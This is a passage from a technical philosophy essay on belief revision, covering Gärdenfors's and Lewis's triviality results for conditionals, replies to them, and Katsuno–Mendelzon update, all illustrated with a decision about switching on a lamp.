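Now take three sentences r, s and t. Each is consistent with K, but no two of them can be true together. Assume that each expansion of K used below is a belief set the agent could have, so that the test and the postulates apply to it.

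1. Because r entails both "r or s" and "r or t", the sets K + (r ∨ s) and K + (r ∨ t) both lie inside K + r.
2. Revise K + (r ∨ s) by "s or t". The two are consistent, since s is consistent with K. By Preservation the agent still believes "r or s", and by Success it believes "s or t". As r excludes both s and t, it must believe s.
3. Revise K + (r ∨ t) by "s or t". By the same reasoning, the agent must believe t.
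4. Revise K + r by "s or t". By monotonicity the result contains both s and t, which cannot be true together.
5. But "s or t" is consistent, so by Consistency the result of revising by it must be consistent too. This is a contradiction.

For example, suppose an agent starts with no opinion about either lamp, and let r be "both are on", s "only B is on" and t "neither is on". Then "r or s" means "B is on", "r or t" means "the lamps match", and "s or t" means "A is off". If the agent believes only that B is on, it will still believe this after revising by "A is off". If it believes only that the lamps match, it will conclude from the same revision that B is off. An agent that believes both lamps are on also believes that B is on and that the lamps match. If it also accepts the conditionals of the agents that hold only one of these beliefs, it accepts both "if A is off, B is on" and "if A is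 off, B is off".

The assumption that people keep their conditionals as they gain factual beliefs is doubtful. In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström imagines someone who believes that the old oak will still stand if there is a storm tomorrow, and who then learns that it is infested with termites. This person may keep every factual belief and still drop the conditional. Losing a belief can also add a conditional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest who stops believing that the man next door is deaf starts to accept that practising the trumpet at night would keep the man awake.

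### Giving up Preservation

Success and Consistency are hard to deny, so one response is to reject Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz doubt that it holds even for learning. For example, a district attorney believes that a suspect is guilty and then finds evidence that makes guilt less likely without ruling it out. If believing something means finding it probable enough, or being prepared to act on it, she may have to stop believing that the suspect is guilty, even though the evidence contradicts none of her beliefs.

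Preservation is easier to defend if belief means certainty, because conditioning leaves a probability of 1 at 1. An agent that plans to change its probabilities in some other way will accept a series of bets over time that guarantees it a loss. Lindström and Rabinowicz are not convinced by this defence either. Someone who is certain that most swans are white, but has no idea how many swans there are, might reasonably begin to doubt it after seeing one black swan after another.

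The lamp example is an argument against Preservation based on action rather than learning. When B's state is open, Preservation makes the agent give switching a score of 9, so anyone who wants the right score must apparently reject Preservation, whatever they think of the Ramsey test.

Monotonicity is harmless once Preservation is dropped. A larger belief set leaves fewer worlds open, so if the agent changes each open world separately, it ends up with fewer worlds. In the example used for the theorem, let the supposition be that someone turns lamp A off. The agent that believes B is on still believes it. The agent that believes the lamps match now leaves open "only B" and "neither", and has no opinion about B. The agent that believes both are on is left with "only B", which agrees with both of the others. Even the oak example fits this account if the conditional about it is ontic. A person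 who believes that the oak would survive a storm rules out every world in which a storm would bring it down, so serious termite damage contradicts what the person believed.

One reply to the lamp argument is that "the lamps match" mentions no time. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that AGM revision suits sentences whose truth value doesn't change, such as "at time 0 the block is on the table". If the sentences about the lamps are dated, the agent can get the right answer without breaking Preservation, as noted earlier.

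Dates don't help when the action is itself evidence, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents. When supposing "I cooperate", a causal decision theorist keeps the other agent's choice fixed in each open world. The causal theorist must therefore give up the belief that both agents will choose alike, even though it was consistent with the supposition, while an evidential decision theorist keeps it.

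Causal decision theorists thus have a reason to reject Preservation that evidential decision theorists don't have. But without Preservation, the agent must know what each open world maps to even under options it has not ruled out, whereas AGM lets it evaluate those options without an ordering.

### Conditionals that are not beliefs

Isaac Levi keeps Preservation and denies that conditionals belong in belief sets. In *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* (1988), he treats a belief set as a standard of serious possibility, by which a sentence is seriously possible if the set does not contain its negation. To accept "if p, then q" is to judge that not-q is not seriously possible relative to K ∗ p, and this judgement is neither true nor false. An agent that gains factual beliefs therefore need not keep its earlier conditionals, so the proof that revision is monotone fails.

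Levi supports this view with an argument that uses neither conditionals nor the Ramsey test. Suppose an agent has no opinion about whether lamp B is on, and its belief set includes the sentence "possibly B is off". When it learns that B is on, it has to drop that sentence, although "B is on" contradicted nothing in the set. Preservation therefore fails once belief sets contain judgements of possibility. Lindström and Rabinowicz report a related result for agents that accept the negation of every conditional that fails the test. Before such an agent believes q, it accepts "it is not the case that if T, then q", where T is any logical truth, because revising by T changes nothing. When it comes to believe q, it loses that sentence, even if it loses no factual beliefs. So the set of everything it accepts, conditionals included, can never gain sentences without losing others.

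Levi's position makes some nested conditionals hard to evaluate. An agent can evaluate "if p, then if q, r" by revising twice, which is what it needs for a plan with two steps. But to evaluate "if the watch will be damaged if I dive with it, I have been cheated", the agent has to suppose a conditional, and on Levi's view it can revise only by factual sentences. He suggests looking for the belief set most like the present one in which the agent would accept the inner conditional, but he is not sure that there is always just one. Being told "if you press that, A will go off" raises the same problem, unless the agent can work out which fact about the wiring the speaker has in mind.

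The bigger problem for a decision-maker is that Levi's view doesn't change the scores. Because he keeps Preservation, an agent that believes only that the lamps match will accept "if B is on, A is on" and still score switching at 9. Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, constructs models in which conditionals have only the role in inference that the test gives them, and argues that one can keep both the test and Preservation. That settles the logical question, but an agent that keeps both still gets the lamps wrong.

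On Lindström's own proposal, conditionals are true or false, but the proposition a conditional expresses depends on the speaker's beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French, but doesn't know where Verdi was from, can truly say "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. If the same sentence expresses different propositions for different believers, one agent can share all of another's beliefs without accepting the same conditional sentences. This dependence on the speaker is plausible for Bizet and Verdi but less useful for the switch, where two advisers who disagree about what pressing it would do can't both be right.

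### Changing the test or the theory of change

Gärdenfors (1987) showed in *Variations on the Ramsey test* that some weaker versions of the test, on which believing both p and q is not enough for accepting "if p, then q", still lead to the same result when combined with Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz weaken the test differently. On their *strict* Ramsey test, an agent accepts p > q in K exactly when q belongs to H ∗ p for every belief set H that includes K. Believing q after revising K by p is no longer enough for accepting p > q, so the proof of monotonicity fails at its first step.

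This can give the right verdict about the lamps. One belief set that includes "the lamps match" also includes "both are off". If revising that larger set by "B is on" leaves A off, the agent does not accept "if B is on, A is on". However, Preservation still governs revision itself, so the agent concludes that A is on whenever it revises by "B is on". Its conditionals and its revisions therefore disagree, and it has to score its options by the conditionals.

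The strict test may seem to make conditionals too hard to accept. A person expects an ordinary match to light if struck, but would stop expecting this on learning that a man is hiding nearby with a fire extinguisher, a possibility they had never considered. Lindström and Rabinowicz reply that the person's new belief set doesn't include the original one, because it lacks the conditional about the match. This reply defends the test but makes it hard to use to find out which conditionals to accept, because the agent must already know which conditionals it accepts to know which larger belief sets to check.

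One could also replace AGM's account of belief change. *A Simple and Non-Trivial Ramsey Test* (2022) defines conditionals using *preferred subtheories*, where the agent sorts its basic beliefs into levels of priority. When it supposes something, it keeps as many beliefs as it consistently can from the top level, then from the next, and so on. The resulting conditionals violate one of the main premises of Gärdenfors's proof. But if "the lamps match" is a basic belief, the agent still expects A to be on, as it did with a belief base. When there is a conflict, the answer depends on the priority levels, so the agent needs some way to set them.

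Friedman and Halpern trace the contradiction to AGM's assumption that sentences do not change their truth value. A sentence about what the agent would believe after a further revision can change its truth value when the agent learns something, even if no sentence about the lamps does. They therefore restrict the troublesome postulate to sentences that don't concern the agent's beliefs. An agent that learns more about the lamps then keeps its factual beliefs but not necessarily its conditionals, so the third belief set in the proof need not include the other two. This explains the contradiction well for epistemic conditionals. But "switching on B would not affect A" concerns the wiring, and it doesn't become false when the agent learns something about the lamps. An agent should be able to keep it as an ordinary belief, and the diagnosis gives no reason why it should not.

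None of these proposals has won general acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2026 revision, nobody has yet constructed AGM-style change operations that researchers generally recognise as adequate for conditional sentences.

### Lewis's triviality result

Graded belief raises a similar problem. Ramsey's footnote also described the two people as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. This suggests that the probability of a conditional should be a conditional probability:

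P(p > q) = P(q | p), whenever P(p) > 0

In *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), Lewis showed that this equation can't hold generally. Suppose that "p and q" and "p and not q" both have positive probability. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(p > q) = P(p > q | q) · P(q) + P(p > q | ¬q) · P(¬q)

If the equation holds for every rational agent, it must still hold for this agent after it learns q by conditioning. Its probability for the conditional is then P(q | p ∧ q), which is 1. After learning not-q instead, its probability for the conditional is P(q | p ∧ ¬q), which is 0. Substituting these values gives

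P(p > q) = 1 · P(q) + 0 · P(¬q) = P(q)

So P(q | p) = P(q), which means that p is never evidence for or against q. This is false whenever three mutually incompatible sentences r, s and t all have positive probability, much as in Gärdenfors's proof. Let p be "r or s" and let q be r. Then P(q | p) is P(r)/(P(r) + P(s)), which is greater than P(r) because t has positive probability and so P(r) + P(s) is less than 1.

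Suppose the lamps are both on with probability 0.45, both off with probability 0.45, and that "only A" and "only B" have probability 0.05 each. The probability that A is on given that B is on is then 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. By Lewis's argument, the conditional "if B is on, A is on" would have to have both this probability and 0.5, the probability that A is on. An agent deciding whether to switch on B should use 0.5, but only because B's switch does not affect A. That figure would be wrong for a lamp that the switch controls.

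### Replies to Lewis

The derivation assumes that the conditional expresses a proposition that is either true or false, that it expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something, and that rational agents may learn q or not-q by conditioning. Critics have questioned all three assumptions.

Ernest Adams held that conditionals have no truth values, and that conditional probability measures how acceptable they are, not how likely they are to be true. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb, 2012) describes Levi's theory as the counterpart of this view for all-or-nothing belief. Both views have trouble with conditionals inside other conditionals. Others keep truth values for conditionals but add to the usual two. *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results* (Mura, 2021) explains that Lewis's proof assumes conditionals are two-valued propositions that combine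 with other sentences in the usual way, so denying this assumption avoids the result.

Lewis stated the second assumption in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986), where he restricted his result to *uniform* interpretations of the conditional. One can reject this assumption by making the meaning of "if" depend on context. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* finds this familiar strategy implausible for one leading theory of conditionals.

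In *Tenable conditionals*, Williams (2010) rejects the assumption about conditioning. He defends the equation only for simple conditionals, whose parts contain no further conditionals. This restriction doesn't block Lewis's derivation, since p and q can both be factual, so Williams also argues that agents should not always learn by conditioning alone. Suppose that among worlds where B is off, the conditional "if B is on, A is on" has probability 0.9 whether or not A is on. Discarding every world where A is on leaves the conditional with probability 0.81, although the probability that A is on given that B is on is now 0. Williams argues that a rational agent would instead make the smallest change that accommodates the evidence and keeps its probabilities for conditionals in line with the equation. On this view, no rational agent has the probabilities that Lewis describes.

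Lewis once suggested treating a conditional as presupposing its antecedent, and measuring its probability on the assumption that what it presupposes is true. Nolan argued in 2026 that this suggestion fails like the others, especially for conditionals inside conditionals. Wolfgang Schwarz replied that the suggestion is incomplete, but that the triviality results do not refute it.

Even a successful reply would not help the agent at B's switch, because all these philosophers are trying to save an equation with P(q | p), which is the wrong quantity if "B is on" stands for the action. With the probabilities above, the equation would give switching a score of 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8, when the correct score is 4. Leaving the switch alone scores 5, so the equation wrongly favors switching.

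Causal decision theorists can face a similar problem if they equate the probability of "if I did a, q would happen" with the chance they expect q to have given a. Leitgeb proves a separate triviality result for this equation. Suppose, for example, that pressing a button would light a lamp with a chance of one half, that nobody presses it, and that the agent knows every fact about the world. If the counterfactual "if I had pressed it, the lamp would have lit" is either true or false, the agent gives it probability 1 or 0. But the expected chance is one half, and the agent should use that value when deciding whether to press. Leitgeb responds by distinguishing two degrees of belief in a counterfactual, one for its being true and one that comes from supposing its antecedent. The two always coincide if the world is deterministic but can differ if it is chancy.

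### Scoring without believing the conditional

Gärdenfors's theorem rules out adding conditionals to an AGM belief set and accepting them by the Ramsey test. Lewis's theorem rules out treating conditionals as ordinary propositions whose probability is always P(q | p), if agents learn by conditioning. The formula for U(a) requires neither, because it uses only the probability of each world on the supposition that the agent does a. An agent can work this out without having any belief of the form "if a, then q".

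The agent can also be uncertain about what its action would do. Suppose each lamp world comes in two versions, one in which B's switch also turns on lamp A and one in which it doesn't. Let the connected version have probability 0.3, whatever the state of the lamps, and let the probability that both lamps are on be 0.5. If the agent switches on B, lamp A will be on with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The agent scores switching at 5.5 and not switching at 5, so it should switch. If an electrician says there is no such connection, the agent learns this as it would learn any other fact, and the score of switching falls to 4.

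In this model, "if I switched on B, A would be on" is true in the worlds where A is already on or the switch is connected to it. It is an ordinary proposition with probability 0.65, which the agent can believe, doubt or bet on. Neither theorem rules this out, because the agent has given up both Preservation and the equation of the conditional's probability with P(q | p). The agent evaluates counterfactuals by changing each open world separately, and the standard theory of that kind of change, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update, is compatible with the Ramsey test.

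## Katsuno–Mendelzon update

The idea of changing each open world separately came from work on databases. Someone who alters a database entry may be correcting a mistake or recording that something has changed. Eva and colleagues trace the distinction to Keller and Winslett Wilkins, who proposed in 1985 that the two cases need different operations, called "knowledge-adding" and "change-recording". Winslett published the first account of change-recording in 1988, building on earlier work by Ginsberg and Smith.

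*On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (Katsuno and Mendelzon 1991) gives postulates for *update*, the operation that records a change in the world. It keeps the name "revision" for learning about a world that stays the same. The version in Gärdenfors's 1992 volume *Belief Revision* gives the example of a database instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5%. This is an update rather than a correction because the old figure was right until the raise.

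A standard example of the difference goes back to Ginsberg. In Eva and colleagues' version, Philippa looks into a badly lit room and sees a book and a magazine, one on the table and the other on the floor, but can't tell which is which. She then supposes that the book were on the floor. Putting a book on the floor doesn't move a magazine, so she should still have no opinion about where the magazine is. But the supposition is consistent with her beliefs, so by Preservation she keeps the belief that exactly one is on the floor and concludes that the magazine is on the table. The agent at B's switch makes the same mistake when it concludes that lamp A is on. According to Aravanis (2021), Katsuno and Mendelzon replied that AGM revision was never meant for such cases, and offered update to handle them.

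### The eight postulates

Let K ⋄ p be the result of updating the belief set K by p. A belief set is *complete* if, for every sentence, it contains that sentence or its negation. A complete and consistent belief set therefore leaves exactly one world open. Katsuno and Mendelzon stated their postulates for a single sentence that sums up everything an agent believes. The postulates for belief sets, with the names Eva and colleagues use, are as follows.

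1. *Success* (U1): p ∈ K ⋄ p. The agent accepts the new sentence.
2. *Stability* (U2): if p ∈ K, then K ⋄ p = K. Updating by something the agent already believes changes nothing.
3. *Consistency Preservation* (U3): if K and p are each consistent, so is K ⋄ p.
4. *Extensionality* (U4): if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ⋄ p = K ⋄ q.
5. *Chernoff* (U5): K ⋄ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ⋄ p) + q. This is the AGM postulate of Superexpansion.
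6. *Reciprocity* (U6): if q ∈ K ⋄ p and p ∈ K ⋄ q, then K ⋄ p = K ⋄ q. If updating by either sentence makes the agent believe the other, both updates have the same result.
7. *Primeness* (U7): if K is complete, then K ⋄ (p ∨ q) ⊆ Cn((K ⋄ p) ∪ (K ⋄ q)). Whatever an agent with one open world believes after updating by "p or q" follows from the results of updating by p and by q, taken together.
8. *Compositionality* (U8): (K ∩ H) ⋄ p = (K ⋄ p) ∩ (H ⋄ p). An agent that can't tell whether K or H is right believes, after the update, whatever the updates of K and H have in common.

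The list omits Inclusion, the AGM postulate that the agent adds nothing except p and its consequences, but Bonanno derives it. Let T be a logical truth. Then p is equivalent to "T and p", so by U4 and U5, K ⋄ p ⊆ (K ⋄ T) + p. Since K contains T, K ⋄ T = K by U2, and therefore K ⋄ p ⊆ K + p.

The update postulates don't imply Preservation, which protects the agent's old beliefs whenever the new sentence is consistent with them. U2 protects them only when the agent already believes the new sentence. Unlike revision, updating never repairs an inconsistent belief set, because such a set leaves no open world to start from.

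Not everyone accepts the postulates. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update operations from the literature and found that most of them violate most of the postulates.

### The closest worlds from each open world

Katsuno and Mendelzon also described update in terms of possible worlds. Let [K] be the set of worlds consistent with K, and [p] the set of worlds where p is true. Each world w has its own closeness ordering, and v ≤_w u means that v is at least as close to w as u is. The ordering must be transitive but may leave some pairs of worlds unranked, and no other world may be as close to w as w itself.

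Their representation theorem covers languages with finitely many atomic sentences. As Becher (1995), in *Unified Semantics for Revision and Update or the Theory of Lazy Update*, presents it, an operation satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when there are orderings of this kind for which

[K ⋄ p] = ⋃_{w ∈ [K]} min([p], ≤_w)

Here min([p], ≤_w) is the set of p-worlds closest to w, meaning that no other p-world is closer. For each open world, the agent finds the closest p-worlds, and it leaves open all the worlds it has found. Katsuno and Mendelzon also gave a ninth postulate, U9, which replaces U6 and U7 when the orderings rank every pair of worlds. Bonanno calls the resulting operation *strong* update.

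The theorem depends mainly on U8, which lets the agent divide a belief set into parts and update each part separately. Any belief set that leaves several worlds open is the intersection of belief sets that leave fewer open, so with finitely many worlds the agent can keep dividing until it is updating one world at a time. The other postulates then ensure that its choices from each world fit a single closeness ordering. With infinitely many worlds, some parts may remain infinite however often the agent divides them. Areces and Becher found in *Update, the Infinite Case* (1999) that the theorem then requires a stronger version of U8. In *Analytic AGM Revision* (2012), they constructed an operation that satisfies all the postulates but doesn't come from any closeness orderings. It treats a belief set differently depending on whether finitely or infinitely many of its open worlds conflict with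 the new sentence.

### Updating the lamps

Suppose that a world is closer to w the fewer lamps differ between them. The agent leaves open "both" and "neither", and updates by "B is on". Lamp B is already on in "both", so the update keeps that world. "Only B" differs from "neither" by one lamp and "both" differs from it by two, so the update replaces "neither" with "only B". The agent now leaves open "both" and "only B". It no longer believes that the lamps match, and it has no opinion about whether A is on.

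This new belief set is not quite enough for a decision. It implies that the agent will end up with 9 or −1 if it switches on B, while leaving the switch alone gives 10 or 0. Since 9 is more than 0, the agent can't rank the options without knowing which outcomes go together. The closeness orderings provide the missing information:

| Open world | Payoff if it leaves the switch alone | World after "B is on" | Payoff if it switches on B |
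|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | Both | 9 |
| Neither | 0 | Only B | −1 |

Switching costs the agent 1 in each open world and gains it nothing, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need the probabilities of the two worlds to decide this, but it would need them for an option that is better in one world and worse in the other, such as the ticket that pays 10 if lamp A is on.

If the agent becomes sure that both lamps are off, only the second row remains, and switching scores −1. That row is unchanged, so merely becoming sure that it won't press the switch doesn't change the agent's opinion of switching, whereas under AGM revision it could.

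### Why the Ramsey test survives

Gärdenfors's theorem depends on revision being monotone, which the Ramsey test requires and Preservation rules out. Update is monotone because of U8. If K ⊆ H, then K ∩ H is just K, so U8 gives

K ⋄ p = (K ⋄ p) ∩ (H ⋄ p) ⊆ H ⋄ p

The agent that starts with more beliefs therefore ends with at least the other agent's.

Becher gives an example in which revision is not monotone. One person knows only that Tweety is a pet. Another knows that Tweety is a normal bird, and therefore that it flies. When both learn that Tweety doesn't fly, the first concludes that it is a cat or a dog, and the second that it has, say, a broken wing. The second person started with more information, but the two conclusions are incompatible.

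Both people would instead update by "Tweety does not fly" if something had just happened to Tweety. The person who knew only that Tweety was a pet thought it might be a bird. In the worlds where it was a bird, it is now an injured bird, and in the others it is still a cat or a dog. This person has to allow for all three possibilities, including the other person's conclusion that Tweety is an injured bird.

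We can then easily define conditionals that obey the Ramsey test. Let p > q be true at a world w when q is true in all the p-worlds closest to w. An agent believes p > q if the conditional is true at every open world. Updating by p leaves open just the p-worlds closest to the agent's open worlds, so the agent believes p > q exactly when q ∈ K ⋄ p.

Preservation fails, as Gärdenfors's theorem implies it must. When the agent updated by "B is on", it gave up "the lamps match", although the two sentences are consistent.

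### Update and counterfactuals as inverses

Grahne (1991), in *Updates and Counterfactuals*, combined the two in one logic, with a symbol for update alongside the symbol for the conditional. Let r be a sentence that sums up what an agent believes, and let r ⋄ p be the sentence that sums up its beliefs after updating by p. Grahne's "Ramsey's Rules" allow one to pass in either direction between

r → (p > q) and (r ⋄ p) → q

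whenever one of them is a theorem. Without these rules, according to Bonanno, Grahne's logic is the same as VCU, one of Lewis's logics of counterfactuals. Grahne proved that the full logic fits the possible-worlds semantics exactly, and concluded that Gärdenfors's result applies only to revision.

Ryan and Schobbens later explained why the rules hold, in work that Bonanno also reports. For a given p, an arrow runs from each world to each of the p-worlds closest to it. The counterfactual p > q is true at a world if *every* arrow that leaves it ends at a world where q is true. The update r ⋄ p is true at a world if *some* arrow that reaches it starts at a world where r is true. Logicians call the counterfactual a universal modality and the update an existential one, and the two use the same arrows in opposite directions. "It will always be the case that" and "it was once the case that" are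 related in the same way, since the first concerns every later time and the second concerns some earlier time.

For the lamps, let p be "B is on" and q be "A is on". There is one arrow from each world:

| From | To | "If B were on, A would be on" at the starting world |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | True |
| Only A | Both | True |
| Only B | Only B | False |
| Neither | Only B | False |

An agent that believes "A is on" leaves open "both" and "only A". The arrow from each leads to "both", so the counterfactual is true at each and the agent believes it. After updating, the agent also believes that A is on. An agent that believes only that the lamps match leaves open "both" and "neither". The arrow from "neither" leads to "only B", so the counterfactual is false at "neither" and the agent doesn't believe it. After updating, the agent leaves open "both" and "only B", so it has no opinion about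 A.

So an agent can't use the result of updating on B being switched on to justify its counterfactual beliefs, or the other way round. Both come from the same arrows, which the agent must already have.

### How far update differs from revision

Becher found a way to build a revision out of the orderings used for update. Suppose that each ordering assigns numerical distances. For the lamps, let the distance between two worlds be the number of lamps that differ. The agent leaves open "both" and "neither", and the distances to the two worlds where B is on are:

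| Open world | Distance to "both" | Distance to "only B" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Update takes the smallest distance in each row, which gives "both" and "only B". Becher's alternative, *lazy update*, takes the smallest distance in the whole table, which gives "both" alone. She proves that lazy update satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

This makes the difference between local and global minimal change precise. Global minimal change rules out "neither" because a lamp would have to change for B to be on there, while in "both" nothing would have to change. That is a sensible reason for an observer who sees a light in B's window, but not for the agent at the switch, which can press it just as easily in either world. The two operations differ only when the agent is unsure which world it is in, because if it leaves only one world open, the table has a single row and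 they agree.

In *Revision vs. Update*, Peppas, Nayak and colleagues (1996) proved that for any consistent belief set K and any AGM revision, some update operator gives the same result as that revision for every new sentence. Such an operator can be built by giving each world that K leaves open its own closeness ordering, which ranks that world first, then the other open worlds, then the remaining worlds in the agent's order of plausibility. If the new sentence is true in some open worlds, the other open worlds move to those, as Preservation requires. If it is true in none, all the open worlds move to the most plausible worlds where it is true, as in Grove's spheres. Peppas and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed K, "revising K is much the same as updating K".

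Bonanno reaches the same conclusion with a semantics that combines a Kripke belief relation with a Lewis *selection function*. The belief relation specifies which worlds the agent considers possible. The selection function takes a world s and a set of worlds E and returns the members of E closest to s, which must include s itself if s is in E. A sentence q belongs to the belief set changed by p when, for every world the agent considers possible, q is true in all the closest worlds where p is true. In other words, the agent believes "if p is (or were) the case, then q is (or would be) the case". Bonanno uses this definition for both revision and update.

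His two models of the lights have the same worlds and the same initial beliefs. In each model, the closest world to "both" where B is on is "both" itself. The models differ only in which world where B is on is closest to "neither". In the revision model it is "both", so the agent believes that A is on if B is. In the update model it is "only B", so the agent has no opinion about A.

Bonanno shows that AGM revision is strong update with U2 strengthened to Preservation and U9 strengthened to Subexpansion. He leaves U8 out of the comparison because his semantics already takes the open worlds one at a time. In terms of selection functions, Preservation becomes "doxastic priority", the rule that if E is true in some open world, then the closest E-worlds to any open world must also be open. Stalnaker proposed a similar rule for indicative conditionals, that the selected world should, where possible,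 be one the speakers have not ruled out.

The restriction "for a fixed K" matters for decisions, however, because the closest world where B is on can change with what else the agent considers possible. The revision model sends "neither" to "both" only because the agent also leaves "both" open. Suppose another agent believes that A is off and has no opinion about B. It leaves open "neither" and "only B", so revising by "B is on" leaves it with "only B". To reproduce this result, an update has to send "neither" to "only B", even though the lamps and the wiring in "neither" are the same for both agents.

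Therefore, no single family of closeness orderings can reproduce revision for every belief set. U8 is the postulate that connects an agent's changes from one belief set with its changes from another, and Areces and Becher point out that AGM has nothing like it. An agent can use one AGM revision for K and another for H and still satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Peppas and colleagues' result holds because their comparison fixes K, which leaves out the connection U8 adds. The agent at the switch needs that connection, because what pressing the switch would do in a given world does not depend on which other worlds the agent has failed to rule out.

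### Supposing and learning

Bonanno argues for reading both operations as forms of supposition, partly because this makes the Success postulate easier to defend. Many critics have found Success unreasonable when p is news, since the agent must then trust p completely, however many beliefs it has to give up. When p is a supposition, the agent only has to believe "if p were the case, p would be the case", which is hard to deny.

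Bonanno's example is a colleague, Louis, whom he believes to be sociophobic. Louis never attends department parties, so Bonanno believes that he missed yesterday's. If Bonanno supposes that Louis did go, he expects that Louis was anxious and left early, as a sociophobic person would. But if he *learned* that Louis had gone, he would look for an explanation. Perhaps Louis is taking medication, or perhaps he was never sociophobic and might have stayed all evening. Bonanno also cites an experiment in which supposing a sentence affected people's probabilities for other sentences less than learning that it was true did.

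Eva and colleagues reach a similar position. They treat revision and update as two ways of supposing, with revision for indicative suppositions and update for subjunctive ones. They don't think the two are deeply different ways of learning, since sentences that specify times can describe a changing world as a static one.

This helps with decision-making, because an agent comparing its options has received no news about any of them. If update is a form of supposition, the agent can use it without pretending it has been told that the lamp is now on. But Bonanno's reading doesn't settle which selection function the agent should use. He suggests that the indicative conditional suits cases where the agent leaves p open, and the subjunctive suits cases where it believes that p is false. An agent that is still deliberating leaves open which option it will take, so by his suggestion it should use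 the indicative, but it needs the subjunctive to get the right answer in the lamp example.

According to Bonanno, Leitgeb reads revision differently, taking q to belong to K ∗ p when the agent would believe q if it believed p. This is a fact about the agent rather than a conditional that the agent believes. Leitgeb's reading fits the lamps better. If the agent believed that B was on, it would believe that A was on too. It doesn't follow that the agent believes A would be on if B were, which is the belief that the score of switching depends on.

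### Where the closeness orderings come from

The lamp example has given the right results so far because closeness was measured by how many lamps change. But the postulates also allow an ordering in which, of the worlds where B is on, "both" is the closest to "neither". An agent with that ordering would believe that switching on B also turns on A, so if both lamps were off, it would score switching at 9 instead of −1. The AGM postulates also allow either score.

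Requiring the fewest changes does not help either, because the count, like Parikh's relevance condition, depends on which sentences are chosen as atomic. Suppose they are "the lamps match" and "B is on". Then going from neither lamp on to both on takes one change, while going to only B on takes two, so the agent wrongly concludes that if B were on, both lamps would be.

Ordinary judgements of similarity can go wrong too. *A dynamic approach to ceteris paribus counterfactuals* (Delkos and Girlando, 2023) discusses Kit Fine's objection to Lewis. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where a small miracle stops the missile is much more like the actual world than one with a nuclear war, so the sentence seems to be false on Lewis's account. A president who updated by that kind of similarity would expect no harm from pressing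 the button. Lewis answered that different contexts call for different standards of similarity. He wrote, "I have not said what system of weights or priorities should be used", and considered this a virtue of his account.

Leaving the orderings open may be a virtue in a theory of what counterfactuals mean, since people use them in different ways. But an agent that has to choose can't use update until something else has supplied the orderings. Update does give the agent a convenient way to store what it knows about the wiring, which can go into the ordering for each world and stay there while the agent's beliefs about the lamps change. If the agent isn't sure whether B's switch also controls A, it can give the connected and unconnected versions of "neither" different orderings, with "both" closest to the first and "only B" closest to the second. But the agent gets those two orderings from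 the wiring, and U1 to U8 would still hold if it had them the wrong way round.

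## Update and the effects of actions: chance, side effects and time

To predict what an action will do, an agent needs particular closeness orderings, which the update postulates don't supply. The best-known proposal for finding them, Winslett's (1988) *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, is older than the postulates. It takes each world the agent leaves open and makes the new sentence true by changing the truth values of a smallest possible set of atomic sentences. One set counts as smaller than another only if the other contains it. If one candidate world changes lamp A and another changes lamps B and C, both can be closest, because neither set contains the other. The agent may also require some sentences, such as laws of physics, to be true in every resulting world.

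When both lamps are off, updating by "B is on" leads to "only B", as it did when closeness was the number of changed lamps. Moving to "only B" changes the lamps in {B}, which is a subset of {A, B}, the set of lamps that moving to "both" changes.

Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* compares updating by p to ordering a robot to look at the real world, make p true according to certain rules, and not report back. In the possible models approach, the rule is to change no more than necessary. The comparison fits an agent that is still deliberating, which also has no report on the results of its options.

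Researchers hoped that such a rule would solve two problems about describing actions. The *frame problem* is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. A room with ten light bulbs has 1,024 possible states, and it is impractical to write down, for each of them, that flipping one switch leaves the other nine bulbs unchanged. The *ramification problem* is how to derive an action's side effects without listing each one.

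### Chance

Suppose a fair coin shows heads. The agent can pay 1 to toss it, and receives 10 if it then shows tails. Tossing has an expected value of 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, and leaving the coin alone is worth 0. The natural description of the result of a toss is "heads or tails", which the agent already believes, so by U2 the update changes nothing. The agent therefore expects the coin to still show heads after a toss, values tossing at −1 and leaves the coin alone.

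Under U1 to U8, some actions can't be represented as an update by any sentence. Lang proves that an action can be represented this way exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be possible in every world, and it must leave unchanged any world it can lead to. Pressing B's switch meets both, because pressing it again leaves the lamp on. Tossing a coin fails the second, because a coin that has landed tails may land heads on the next toss. Flipping an ordinary switch also fails the second, because another flip undoes the first. To represent the flip as an update, the agent has to describe it as "put the switch up" or "put the switch down", depending on where the switch is.

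If we drop U2, we can model the toss as an update by a logical truth, with an ordering that puts the heads world and the tails world equally close to each of them. This gives the right possibilities, but the sentence we update by carries no information about the action, so everything the agent knows about tossing is in the ordering.

Updating by an "or" statement causes problems even when U2 doesn't apply. Suppose both lamps are off and a helper is about to switch on at least one of them. The helper might switch on both, but in the possible models approach, updating by "A is on or B is on" rules this out, because switching on both lamps changes more than switching on only one. An agent that reasons this way would pay nothing for a ticket that pays 10 if both lamps come on.

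U5 causes the problem here. Updating by "A is on" should leave open only the world where A alone is on. U5 implies that if A is on in a world that is open after updating by "A is on or B is on", then that world is also open after updating by "A is on". The world where both are on isn't open after updating by "A is on", so it can't be open after updating by "A is on or B is on".

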